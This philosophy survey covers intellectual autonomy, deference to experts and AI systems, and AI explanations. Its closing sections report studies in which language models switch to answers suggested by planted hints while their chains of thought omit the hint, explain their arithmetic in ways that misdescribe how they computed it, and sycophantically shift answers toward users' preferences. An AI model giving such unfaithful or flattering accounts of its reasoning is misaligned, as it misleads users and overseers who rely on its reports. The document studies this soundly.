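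Tanesini denies that autonomy is a virtue, because on her account an autonomous person may judge badly. But she describes vices on either side of it. Arrogant and narcissistic people overrate their own judgement, a condition she calls hyper-autonomy, while servile and timid people have lost confidence in theirs. She thinks both kinds of vice can result from social oppression. People whose opinions are regularly ignored may stop forming reasons of their own, and privileged people may learn to think too well of themselves.

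For Tanesini, autonomy matters because it allows people to be informants, which again makes it useful to others. An informant vouches for what she says and can answer for it, unlike a student whose sweat merely shows that he has been running. But an informant need not have worked everything out for herself. A patient who trusts her doctor for good reasons can responsibly pass on what the doctor said.

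According to Levy's *Against Intellectual Autonomy* (2023), Heather Battaly thinks we need two virtues: intellectual autonomy, the disposition to think independently, and intellectual interdependence, the disposition to think with others and consult them. She argues that people can go wrong in one without going wrong in the other. For example, someone who firmly believes in intelligent life elsewhere in the universe thinks too independently but doesn't defer too little, because nobody else knows either.

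Levy replies that this person could learn that nobody knows only from experts in astronomy, biology and other fields, so her mistake is a failure to listen after all. He concludes that interdependence is enough by itself and that philosophers should drop the term "intellectual autonomy". To show why names matter, he imagines a planet whose philosophers praise a virtue called "shouting down". They explain that it means refusing to listen to the right people at the right times, so in practice it usually requires listening politely. Levy thinks "autonomy" is almost as bad a name for a virtue that people exercise mainly by thinking with others or deferring to them. He also thinks the name makes it harder for philosophers to answer people on social media who tell others to "do your own research".

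Matheson admits that it sounds odd to tell the Maverick to be more autonomous. It sounds equally odd to tell a rash person to be more courageous, and he suggests that both sound odd because most people err in the other direction. Whether most people do defer too much is an empirical question, and the conspiracy theorists Levy has in mind may well defer both too little and too much, rejecting experts and believing whatever they read online. A new name would not help them much, because they need a better idea of whom to trust.

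Levy considers one possible drawback of giving up the old ideal. People who see themselves as thinking together may keep their doubts to themselves, which would deprive the group of independent judgement. He answers that institutions such as anonymous peer review make disagreement easier and put it to good use. This is a fair answer for scientific journals, but less so for a hospital team whose senior member speaks first. Levy has not entirely given up the word "autonomy". Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Epistemic Autonomy* announces a book he wrote with J. Adam Carter, published in October 2026 and subtitled *Epistemic Autonomy Beyond the Myth of Independence*.

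### Relational, divided and graded accounts

Other philosophers keep the concept and revise it. Relational accounts, such as Benjamin Elzinga's (2019), hold that intellectual autonomy requires certain relations with other people. Heidi Grasswick, whom Matheson follows, distinguishes two ways it does. Children learn language and reasoning skills from others, and adults think for themselves partly by considering other viewpoints and answering objections. Sato (2018), in *An Interpersonal-Epistemic Account of Intellectual Autonomy*, adds that people seldom notice their own stereotypes and need others to question them. This makes the choice between asking and thinking less stark, because Luna could ask Cora to challenge her reasoning instead of asking for the answer.

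Nguyen (2018) argues in *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy* that there are several kinds of autonomy and that they conflict. He is responding to the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who worries that many practical arguments now draw on several specialised fields, so that nobody can judge a whole argument, just as nobody could judge the whole of Hardwig's physics paper.

Someone who understands the reasons for herself has what Nguyen calls direct autonomy. When she cannot, she may still have delegational autonomy, which means choosing for good reasons whom to trust. She can test a supposed expert at throwing axes by handing him an axe. She cannot test theoretical physicists so directly, but nuclear engineers depend on their results, and she can see whether reactors work. Management autonomy is control over how whole fields of knowledge fit together, which requires treating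 each field as a closed box and attending only to its inputs and outputs.

Nguyen thinks that such boxes can prevent mistakes. In one of his examples, he learns an exercise for stiff shoulders from a physical therapist and teaches it to his friends, not knowing that it is useless for shoulders stiff from a car accident and makes one rare nerve problem worse. Because he knows how the exercise works, he feels confident teaching it, though he isn't competent to judge who should do it. Similarly, the inventors of a new blood test could explain every step to other scientists, who might then misapply it, or they could run a laboratory that accepts samples and returns one number with a list of warnings. Explaining the steps better serves direct autonomy, but the closed laboratory makes it easier for a researcher to combine results from many fields without misusing them.

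Luna may therefore be managing her beliefs well when she declines to study a question. But somebody in Nguyen's laboratory understands the blood test and can tell when it fails. Even the makers of a neural network do not understand how it reaches its results, so a user who wants delegational autonomy has to rely much more on testing those results.

Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, treat autonomy as a matter of degree. They list four typical features:

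- working things out for oneself
- trusting others with good reason
- forming beliefs without bypassing one's own cognitive abilities
- believing conscientiously

Bracker and van Woudenberg ask whether someone who gets an instant answer from an AI system is copying instead of understanding. They think the effect on her autonomy depends on her abilities and on how well she understands AI. Nine-year-old Agnes has minimal autonomy when she uses Grammarly, a program that corrects writing. If Agnes were a professional editor, she could use the same program and remain highly autonomous, presumably because she could recognise and reject a bad correction. They also warn of "autonomy self-deception", in which people believe they are still competent while they are becoming dependent. The editor could deceive herself in this way if she accepted corrections for years without checking them.

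A graded account of autonomy fits such cases better than a yes-or-no verdict, but a list of features does not give their relative weights. Suppose one student copies a correct proof from a system she has good reason to trust, and another works out a faulty proof alone. Each has a feature that the other lacks. Which student did better depends on whether the aim was to get a true answer or to understand it, which is the distinction Matheson draws.

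### Deferring on moral questions

It seems fine that Luna cannot explain why caffeine has the formula it does. But suppose Cora also tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Luna believes her and gives up meat. If asked why it is wrong, Luna can only say that Cora told her so. This seems odd, even though she trusts the same sensible friend in both cases. Philosophers discussed this puzzle about moral deference before Matheson extended it to other subjects.

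Alison Hills argued in 2009 that Luna lacks moral understanding. She may know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't grasp how the reasons against it make it wrong. Even if Cora added that animals suffer, Luna could believe her and still not see why that makes eating them wrong. Hills thinks this matters because a good person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and can justify it to others. Luna will also have trouble with new cases, such as whether she may eat oysters. She seldom needs to justify the formula of caffeine or apply it to new cases.

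Luna's belief may seem odd for other reasons. Nguyen mentions Michael Cholbi and Sarah McGrath among philosophers who point out that we cannot test moral experts by their results, as we can many other experts. Cora's chemistry has passed many tests, but no experiment could show that she is usually right about ethics. If this is why Luna's belief seems odd, the problem is her lack of evidence that Cora is reliable about ethics, rather than anything special about morality. Luna would be just as wrong to trust a chemist with no training and no record.

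In a 2012 defence of moral testimony, Paulina Sliwa pointed out that people often take moral advice and that there is usually nothing wrong with doing so. A woman who is angry with her brother may sensibly ask a friend whether she is being unfair to him, because she knows her anger could distort her judgement. Sliwa thinks something other than taking advice is wrong in the cases philosophers find troubling. Some involve controversial questions, such as whether to eat meat, on which it is hard to know whose word to take. Others involve questions with such obvious answers that anyone who needs to ask must lack ordinary decency.

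The quarrel with the brother avoids both faults. If the friend says that the woman owes her brother an apology, and she trusts the friend and apologises, she has done better than if she had waited until she could see for herself that she owed one. Sliwa seems right that she should take the advice. But her brother might reasonably be disappointed to learn that she did not see what she had done wrong, and that is the understanding Hills thinks she lacks.

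## When to defer to an authority, human or artificial, 2012 to 2026

### Zagzebski's preemption thesis

A person who consults an authority still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. For example, a patient who has read a little about a stroke drug may think she should not take it, while a specialist tells her that she should. She could treat the specialist's verdict as one strong reason and weigh it together with what she has read, which philosophers call the total evidence view. Or she could set her own reasons aside and believe the specialist, which they call preemption.

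Zagzebski defended preemption in her 2012 book, *Epistemic Authority*. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) restates the thesis that when an authority believes something, that fact is a reason to believe it that replaces a person's other relevant reasons rather than simply being added to them. By an authority she means someone whom a person conscientiously judges more likely than herself to get the truth. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that an object or even a strategy can play this role, and Zagzebski gives satellite navigation as an example.

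She took the idea from Joseph Raz's account of political authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz's usual test of whether one person has authority over another is whether the second would act better on the reasons she already has by following the first's directives than by working out for herself what those reasons require. For example, a driver who wants to avoid a crash on an unfamiliar mountain road will probably do better by obeying the speed limits than by judging each bend. But she gets that benefit only if the limit replaces her own estimate, because if she obeys it only when it seems right to her, she is still relying on her own judgement.

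Zagzebski argues that a person is justified in taking someone as an authority on what to believe if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to form a true belief, and avoid a false one, by believing what the authority believes than by trying to work it out herself. In a second version, she must judge that the authority's belief is more likely to survive her own conscientious reflection than the one she would reach herself. She makes the judgement herself in both versions, so Zagzebski thinks that believing on authority follows from self-government and does not conflict with it.

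Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts preemption but thinks Zagzebski relies too heavily on Raz. A law telling everyone to drive on the left creates a new reason to do so, but a specialist cannot create a reason to believe that a drug works. She can only pass on the good reasons she has, and if she has none, her word is misleading. So it is not enough that she is more reliable than the person asking. In Keren's example, Al knows that he is very likely to get a question wrong and that Sue, a second-year student, is slightly less likely to, but this doesn't justify him in believing her. Zagzebski agrees that an authority must do better than that, and Keren adds that Al needs reason to think Sue has good grounds for her view. This requirement is harder to meet with a neural network, because the user may have evidence that it is usually right but no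 evidence of what grounds it has, if any.

### The track-record argument in numbers

Raz's main argument for preemption concerns someone deciding whether to sell shares. All she knows about a financial expert is that the expert makes the right decision more often than she does. If she always follows the expert, she will be right as often as the expert is. If she weighs the expert's advice against her own opinion, she will sometimes follow her own opinion, which is less reliable. Zagzebski applies the same argument to beliefs. Meehl gives a similar explanation of why predictions become less accurate when people feel free to overrule a formula.

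To test the argument, suppose that an authority answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90 per cent of the time, and a user 70 per cent of the time. Suppose too that "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right, and that the two make their mistakes independently. Out of 100 questions, they will on average do as follows:

| | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Authority right | 63 | 27 |
| Authority wrong | 7 | 3 |

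They disagree on 34 questions, and the authority is right on 27 of those, or 79 per cent. If the user knows nothing more about a particular disagreement, she should never switch to her own answer. Switching in a random half of the disagreements would lower her score from 90 to 80. This part of the argument holds even if their mistakes are not independent, because an authority with these scores will always be right in at least 75 per cent of disagreements.

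But the user also has to decide how confident to be. On the 66 questions where she and the authority agree, they are right 63 times, or 95 per cent. If she ignores her own opinion, she will be 90 per cent confident in every answer, when she ought to be 95 per cent confident where they agree and 79 per cent confident where they disagree. So her opinion is useful even if it never changes her answer, because she can use it to decide when to check. The 34 disagreements include 7 of the authority's 10 mistakes, so a patient who sought a second opinion whenever she disagreed with the first would recheck about a third of the answers and catch most of the wrong ones. This works only if she formed her opinion independently of the authority.

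Keren uses the same disagreements differently. Unlike a shareholder, who must either sell or keep her shares, someone considering a question can suspend judgement. If the user believed an answer only when she and the authority agreed, she would hold 3 false beliefs per 100 questions instead of the authority's 10. Zagzebski replies that an authority can suspend judgement too, and that people should then do the same. This doesn't fully answer Keren, because the authority would usually decide without knowing that the user disagrees. Zagzebski's stronger reply is that the right policy depends on how much someone hates error compared with how much she loves truth. In this example the user would avoid 7 false beliefs but give up 27 true ones, which is worthwhile only if she thinks a false belief is nearly four times as bad as a true one is good.

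So far the user has known only her overall score, but people usually think they know more than that, because they feel surer of some answers than of others. Suppose she really is right 95 per cent of the time on some questions, perhaps those about her own medical history, while the authority is still right 90 per cent of the time. If she overrides it on those questions, she gains 5 percentage points. But if she only feels that sure, and is actually right 70 per cent of the time, she loses 20. If she feels equally sure about both kinds of question, at least four in five must be of the first kind for her to break even. She needs good calibration, which means that her confidence matches how often she is right.

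When other people side with the user against an authority, it matters whether they reached their answers independently. One or two independent dissenters who are each right 70 per cent of the time should not outweigh the authority. If three such dissenters independently reach the same answer, they are right about 59 per cent of the time. If all three took their answer from one website, they count as a single dissenter, and the authority is right 79 per cent of the time.

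The choice between preemption and the total evidence view therefore depends largely on calibration and independence, which vary by user and question. A user should weigh her own reasons if she is well calibrated and has information the authority lacks, but not, at least when choosing her answer, if reading an article is always enough to make her feel certain.

### Objections to preemption

Someone may also be wrong about who the authorities are. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues, as Lange reports, that preemption can trap people in irrational or corrupt communities, because they have learned to trust misguided authorities and are then told to set aside whatever might make them doubt. This seems especially damaging to Zagzebski's second test. Someone raised in a cult may conscientiously judge that its teachings will survive her reflection, since the cult also taught her how to reflect.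 However, Zagzebski says that a member of a church may conclude after reflection that one of its teachings is wrong, and that if this happens often, it will weaken her belief that the church is generally more likely to be right than she is. She also thinks communities must listen to outside criticism, though the members of a corrupt community are the people least likely to hear it.

Christoph Jäger raises a different worry about preemption, which he calls a "Hobbesian approach," in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). He thinks it fails worst when a person already agrees with the authority. Suppose Dana, a logic student, has seen for herself why De Morgan's law is valid, and then learns that her professor believes it too. The preemption thesis seems to require her to replace her own reasons with the fact that he believes it. She would still believe the law,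 but no longer because she understood it.

Lange lists Katherine Dormandy, Jäger and Keren among the critics who think that people can end up worse off when they stop basing a belief on their original reasons for it. For example, a patient who had discarded her own reasons for taking a drug would have no reason left to take it if she stopped trusting her doctor. Lackey goes further in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), arguing that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with the authority's, and therefore should never believe preemptively.

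In a paper also called *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann defend a more limited version. They argue that a layperson who learns what an authority believes usually gains two reasons, one to share the belief and one to think that it comes from a better assessment of the evidence she has herself. The second reason is a defeater. Because of it, she should no longer rely directly on that evidence, although it does not show that her own conclusion is false. For example, if she has read that the drug can cause bleeding, she should assume that the specialist knows this too and has weighed it better than she could.

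In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel sets two limits on this version. Only evidence within the authority's field loses its force, since a heart specialist has no special skill in judging whether the patient can afford the drug. Even that evidence keeps its force if the patient has reason to think the specialist overlooked it. Hexsel also applies the thesis only to laypeople who are far behind the authority, which exempts Dana, who can follow the proof as well as her professor. Constantin and Grundmann's approach also partly answers the worry about lost grounds, because the patient can remember her old reasons and return to them if she stops trusting the doctor.

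Hexsel reconstructs the argument for this version in terms of degrees of confidence. If a layperson gives any weight to her own evidence, her confidence will differ from the authority's. But she has reason to think the authority's confidence is more accurate, so it would be irrational to adopt any other. Lackey replies that a layperson might do better by agreeing with the authority except when she is sure it is wrong. Thomas Grundmann answers that laypeople are often certain of things that are false, and their certainty may result from how little they know. This is the problem of calibration again, and Grundmann is right that feeling sure is not enough reason to disagree with the authority.

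The argument still proves less than it seems to. In the example with scores of 90 and 70 per cent, the user's most accurate level of confidence was 95 or 79 per cent, depending on whether she agreed with the authority, even though the authority was far more reliable than she was. Her opinion improved the estimate because it was independent. If the specialist has already considered everything the patient knows, her opinion adds little or nothing. Constantin and Grundmann are therefore right about evidence the authority has already used, and the total evidence view is right about the rest. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz, in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, argue more formally that preemption is false under reasonable assumptions about reliability.

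Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021) is aimed at both the limited version and the original. One of her examples is an American gynaecologist who used his medical expertise to sexually assault thousands of patients over 30 years. If such a doctor tells a worried patient that his conduct is standard practice, preemption seems to require her to believe him, since the question is medical and he is the expert. Hexsel replies that preemption applies to what an authority believes, and this doctor is lying. If the patient already has signs that he is assaulting her, she has no good reason to think he believes what he says, so preemption does not stop her from relying on what she has noticed.

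Hexsel's reply may save the thesis, but it protects patients less than it appears to. A patient who does not know what a normal examination involves may blame her unease on her own ignorance, which is what a predatory doctor counts on. She should set the unease aside if it is a medical opinion but not if it is evidence about the doctor's honesty, so she has to decide which it is. It would be safer to give it weight from the beginning.

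Experts can also lose their authority by what they say. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* discusses an expert who announces that it will rain millstones tomorrow. Most people would conclude that he was no authority on the weather, but only by relying on their own knowledge of it. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a more general tension between using evidence to identify authorities and believing them on their authority. If a patient can use what she knows about medicine to judge whether her specialist is competent, she can use it again whenever the specialist says something she finds hard to believe. A preemptionist needs to explain how odd an answer must be before she may use her own knowledge to question it.

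### Can an AI system be an authority?

Zagzebski's example of satellite navigation suggests that a machine can be an authority, though she thinks that trust between people makes human authority stronger. Rico Hauswald argues more directly for artificial epistemic authorities. According to Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Hauswald starts from the idea that people normally defer to authorities. He finds that people already defer to some things that have no beliefs, or that do not pass on information by testifying, so he revises the concept of authority to let AI systems qualify. A novice may then have to choose between two AI systems that contradict each other, which is a version of Goldman's problem.

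Lange finds it so plausible that some AI systems already serve as authorities that he would rather reject theories requiring an authority to have beliefs. People's habit of consulting a source is not enough to show that it is an authority, since many people consult horoscopes. Lange also requires that the system actually be better placed than its user in the field in question, and horoscopes are not.

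Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that AI systems cannot be experts, however accurate their predictions, because expertise requires understanding and certain intellectual abilities, and AI systems lack both. According to IBME's *New Publication*, a summary from an institute at the University of Zurich, they allow AI systems, including language models, at most a weak kind of authority in some contexts. But if a person uses a system skillfully, the two can form a hybrid that is both an expert and an authority. The radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial may be an example, because the trial tested how well they and the program performed together.

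Their denial does not affect the arithmetic, since an authority that is right 90 per cent of the time is right in 79 per cent of disagreements whether or not it understands anything. But understanding may matter when a case differs from those in the record. A doctor who knows why a drug works can often tell when a patient is unusual and the normal advice doesn't apply. If a system has no such understanding, the user or somebody else has to watch for unusual cases, which is a good reason to prefer the hybrid. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, rejects artificial authority on the different ground that language models cannot take responsibility or be held accountable. This objection is close to Koskinen's worry about scientific instruments, and one could answer it the same way, by asking whether the people who make and test the system can be held accountable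 for it.

Another dispute is whether an AI system's answer is testimony. It is if testimony is anything one is told, but Bell points out that most philosophical accounts require the speaker to intend to communicate something, and he presumes that current AI systems have no intentions. *The value of testimonial-based beliefs in the face of AI-generated quasi-testimony* discusses the idea that AI systems' utterances are "quasi-testimony", which resembles testimony but lacks some of its basic features. On one theory, those features include a relationship of trust that social norms support. Someone who lies to a friend wrongs her and may lose the friendship, a risk that a chatbot doesn't face when it misleads her.

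Bell doubts that it helps much to revise old concepts or invent new ones such as "AI-testimony". He proposes that philosophers model AI systems as human testifiers, in the way scientists use one thing as a model of another, and this requires asking which similarities matter for the question at hand. For example, a layperson often cannot follow how either an AI system or a human expert reaches its conclusions, so some of what philosophers have worked out about deferring to experts may carry over to AI. Bell also mentions that the two may differ because language models tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with users too readily.

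This approach seems sensible, because the patient cares more about whether she may believe the answer by default than about what to call it. Reid thought she may believe people by default, but he relied partly on their natural inclination to tell the truth, which a model of an AI system as a testifier would have to leave out. So she still needs evidence that the system is reliable, even if "testimony" is the right word.

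### Lange's case against AI preemptionism

Lange uses the term "AI preemptionism" for the view that a user should let an artificial authority's output replace her own reasons. He thinks this view is even more appealing than its counterpart for human experts, because some specialised systems are more accurate than people, never get tired, and give reproducible results. But he argues that three familiar objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is an AI.

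The first objection is that even a good authority may not have considered everything the layperson knows. Lange expects an AI system's impressive record and hidden workings to make users assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. The patient might think that a program with such a good record must have allowed for her kidney trouble, even though nobody had entered that information. She would be less likely to assume this of a doctor who had not asked about it.

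Lange's second objection extends Lackey's point about corrupt communities. AI systems can shape what people see and read, often without their noticing, and so reinforce the beliefs that make people trust the systems. He adds that people can catch a human expert in a contradiction or a lapse in professional standards, whereas AI systems do not hesitate or express doubt and so give fewer signs that something is wrong. This is truer of an image classifier that returns only a score than of a chatbot, which can contradict itself and express uncertainty. But a chatbot may sound just as sure when it is wrong, so users cannot rely on these signs.

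The third objection is that a preemptionist gives up her own grounds and, with an opaque system, gets none in return. When a human expert does not explain herself, colleagues can still partly reconstruct her reasoning because she works within shared standards. Lange imagines a doctor who adopts a program's diagnosis without knowing which features it weighed most heavily. If she then stops using her own medical reasoning, her belief depends entirely on the program and she understands nothing about why it is true. The objection is weaker when a system gives reasons the doctor can check.

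Lange therefore proposes what he calls a total evidence view. A user should withhold or reconsider deference to an artificial authority in any of these cases:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- Another authority of comparable reliability, human or artificial, disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

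In all other cases she should defer.

A radiologist using a program that does one thing might be able to apply these conditions. She can find out which machines and patients its makers tested it on, keep a record of its mistakes, ask a colleague, and compare the image with the patient's notes. A patient at home who asks a chatbot about her drug would find this much harder. The chatbot will answer almost any medical question, and its answer may not show whether anyone has tested it on questions like hers. She is also unlikely to notice recurring errors, because she asks about each drug once and may never learn whether the advice was good.

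The patient can easily find a source that disagrees by asking her pharmacist or a second chatbot. But she then has to judge whether that source is comparably reliable, which is Goldman's problem again. If both chatbots agree, their agreement may be weak evidence, because systems trained on much the same text can make the same mistakes.

She is best placed to apply the last condition, because she knows things about herself that the system does not. Lange suggests that she can tell the system these things and ask for an updated assessment, or weigh them against its answer herself. The first method requires her to recognise which facts matter and to state them neutrally. She may fail to mention a herbal remedy that interacts with the drug because she does not think of it as medicine. If she shows that she would rather not take the drug, a sycophantic system may change its answer to match her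 preference.

Lange accepts that few current systems would qualify as artificial authorities under his account. A system would need a sustained record of accuracy, continual checks, and a way for users to tell when not to defer to it. He thinks some medical imaging programs come close. The rule that users should defer in all other cases therefore applies only to systems that meet these conditions, and most general-purpose chatbots do not. A patient who follows Lange strictly should not defer to her chatbot by default, though she may treat its answer as a reason to look further.

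Once a system qualifies, Lange's rule looks more like preemption with a list of exceptions than like weighing all the evidence, though it may still be a good rule. Lange says that the user should add the system's output to her other reasons, not replace them with it. But if none of his four conditions holds, she defers, and her own reasons have no effect on what she believes. Constantin and Grundmann would give her much the same advice, since they also limit deference to the authority's field and let her use evidence that the authority seems to have ignored.

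The rule would differ more if it specified how confident the user should be. Someone who weighed all her evidence would be less sure after disagreeing with the system, even if she still accepted its answer, and might ask for another test before agreeing to surgery. Lange's conditions cover disagreement with another comparable authority, but not with the user.

This gap also affects his claim that the rule will keep experts in practice. He argues that doctors must stay mentally active because they have to watch for reasons not to defer. But a radiologist who looks for such reasons only after seeing the program's score is not reading the mammogram for herself. She may lose some of the skill she needs to spot its errors, and her opinion will be less independent of the program's. She could avoid both problems by reaching her own verdict first, but that would take more time, and saving time is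 one of the main reasons for using the program.

### Conditions for the makers of AI systems

If ordinary users cannot tell when to defer, other people could make some of those judgements for them. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions that AI systems should meet before people trust them: demonstrable competence, falsifiability, and behaviour that shows intellectual virtues. Marchal, Chan and colleagues work at Google, which sells AI systems, and they are mainly concerned with AI agents that look for information and act on it without constant human direction.

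To demonstrate a system's competence, developers would have to meet agreed standards in each field before releasing it widely, including tests that experts supervise. Marchal and colleagues want these tests to check whether a system keeps its knowledge up to date. For example, a system that learns there is a new pope should also revise what it says about the Church's views, if these have changed. A system should also distinguish established facts from inferences, opinions and speculation, which current models often confuse. Published test results would help the patient apply Lange's first condition, because she could find out whether anyone had validated the system for questions about drugs.

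Marchal and colleagues use "falsifiability" to mean that a system should present its claims in a way that lets people prove them wrong. On request, it should show what evidence and tools it used and how it weighed conflicting evidence, and it should state when its conclusion would no longer hold. Stating this would be particularly useful to the patient. If the system told her that its advice applied only to people with healthy kidneys, she would know to mention her kidney trouble, even if she had not realised it was relevant.

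The third condition includes being truthful, admitting the limits of one's knowledge, and revising conclusions in light of new evidence. Marchal and colleagues judge systems by whether they reliably behave in these ways, regardless of what goes on inside them, and so do not need to settle whether a machine can really be honest. They acknowledge that current models still make things up, are often overconfident, and can give plausible explanations that do not reflect how they reached an answer. By their own account, current systems do not fully meet the second and third conditions.

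Marchal and colleagues think AI systems also need institutions around them, as human experts have peer review and penalties for dishonesty. They propose secure credentials that identify an AI agent's developer, version and main training data. They also want the public to help decide how much error is acceptable in fields such as medicine and law. These arrangements would give the patient better reasons for trusting or distrusting the source of the answer about her drug, though she still could not check the answer herself. She would depend on the people who ran the tests and issued the credentials, as she already depends on those who license her doctor.

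If two trustworthy agents disagree, Marchal and colleagues suggest that a third could examine both their records and decide between them. Its verdict would be more reliable if its developers had built and trained it separately from the other two. Twelve rounds of checking missed the error in Nie's proof, which suggests that another AI reviewer may repeat the others' mistake.

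## Whether an AI's explanation gives the user reasons, 2016 to 2026

### Reporting a process and offering an argument

Chatbots give reasons for most of their answers, and many also show some of their working. An explanation may report how the system produced the answer, or it may offer an argument that the user can check for herself. When a patient finds an explanation convincing, whether she believes the answer on direct evidence or still defers to the chatbot depends on which kind of explanation it is.

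An AI's explanation can give a good argument for an answer even if it misdescribes how the AI reached it. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, traced how one of those models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total roughly, another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked to explain, the model described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, although it had never carried the 1. The argument is still sound, and anyone who can add can use it to confirm the answer.

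Several philosophers think that people who ask for an explanation usually want an argument. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) points out that someone who asks "why?" about an AI system's answer is looking for a justification, not only a cause. Singer and Garzino Demo make the same point about science in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026). Like Koskinen, they think a scientist's stated reasons matter because colleagues can examine them, not because they describe what went on in her head.

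*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* takes the opposite view, arguing that displayed reasoning makes a system seem to understand its subject, so people defer to it more than its record warrants. It says AI training courses should warn users against asking a model for its reasons.

Which view is right depends on how much the user can check. Suppose a chatbot tells the patient to ask about a lower dose because the kidneys clear the drug from the blood and her test shows that hers work slowly. She can see that the conclusion follows and check the test result against her clinic's letter. She has to take the claim about the drug on trust, but she can now ask her pharmacist a precise question about it. Until she does, it matters how the chatbot reached its answer, since it may have suggested a lower dose only because she was reluctant to take the drug.

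A user learns less than she might think from finding a chatbot's argument convincing. Suppose the chatbot's answers are right 80 per cent of the time, and its arguments convince her for 90 per cent of the right answers and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. Being convinced multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 90/60, or 1.5, which raises the probability only to about 86 per cent. If the arguments for wrong answers convinced her just as often as those for right ones, the probability would stay at 80 per cent. Redoing a sum gives her much better evidence, because a wrong answer will almost always fail the check.

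### Explanations added afterwards

Before chatbots, researchers mostly relied on post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method tries to show how a model reached a decision it has already made. A well-known example is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. To explain how a program classified a photograph, LIME makes many copies with different patches hidden, records how the program's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula shows which patches mattered most. Other methods give counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have altered the decision. A bank might tell an applicant that its program would have approved her loan if she had earned £3,000 more.

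Such explanations can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and his colleagues deliberately trained a program to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed its results to 27 students who had studied machine learning, and 10 of them trusted it. After LIME revealed that the program relied on the snow, only 3 did.

The main objection is that a simple account of a complicated model must leave something out. An account that matched the model in every case could replace it, which is one reason Rudin prefers readable models from the start. If the account matches only in most cases, a user cannot tell whether her case is an exception. It may also leave out what matters most. Bigdeli et al. (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, mention the risk of "fairwashed" explanations, which make an unfair model look fair. A lender's explanation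 might list income and debts but omit the applicant's postcode, even if the postcode affected the decision.

A true explanation may not show that the model works well. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting one decision from justifying the use of a model for everyone it might affect. The loan applicant can point out that the bank has recorded her income wrongly, but she has not learned whether people who earn £3,000 more are more likely to repay. For that she would need evidence about how the model's predictions turned out. For this reason, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues, cited in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argued in 2021 that explanations should not replace rigorous validation in medicine.

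### Testing displayed reasoning with planted hints

Many current language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This usually makes them more accurate, because they can build on what they have already written. The text also looks like a record of how they reached the answer. Users may see only a summary written by a smaller model, or a label such as "analysing".

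To find out whether a chain of thought mentions what influenced the answer, researchers plant a hint in the question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, first gave a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer. He then asked again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. If the model switched to C, he counted the hint as having influenced it. The model's score is

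(switches in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young later tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in about 70 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged a hint from a stolen answer key 79 per cent of the time, a professor's opinion 54 per cent, and a claim that they had given the same answer before 36 per cent.

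These scores depend heavily on how the test is designed and scored. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent in Young's study, nearly twice its earlier score. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the AI model he used as a judge applied a broader definition of acknowledging a hint. When he scored the same responses by another method, one model's result rose from 68 to 99 per cent. So these scores are a poor guide to how often a model omits something important in ordinary use.

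A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87 per cent of the chains of thought but only 29 per cent of the final answers, which are the part most people read. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought that leaves out the hint may be incomplete rather than false, because any verbal account of what a network computes has to be selective. When they replaced chains of thought that had failed the hint test with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60 per cent of cases for one model with one kind of hint. The text had therefore helped produce the answer, even though it did not mention the hint.

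Zaman and Srivastava also had models answer each question many times. With the professor's hint, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 chains of thought. But a model that mentioned the hint only 13 per cent of the time would do about as well over 16 independent attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). A user normally reads only one chain of thought. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission is not a falsehood, but an account that leaves out the deciding factor can still mislead a user who relies on it.

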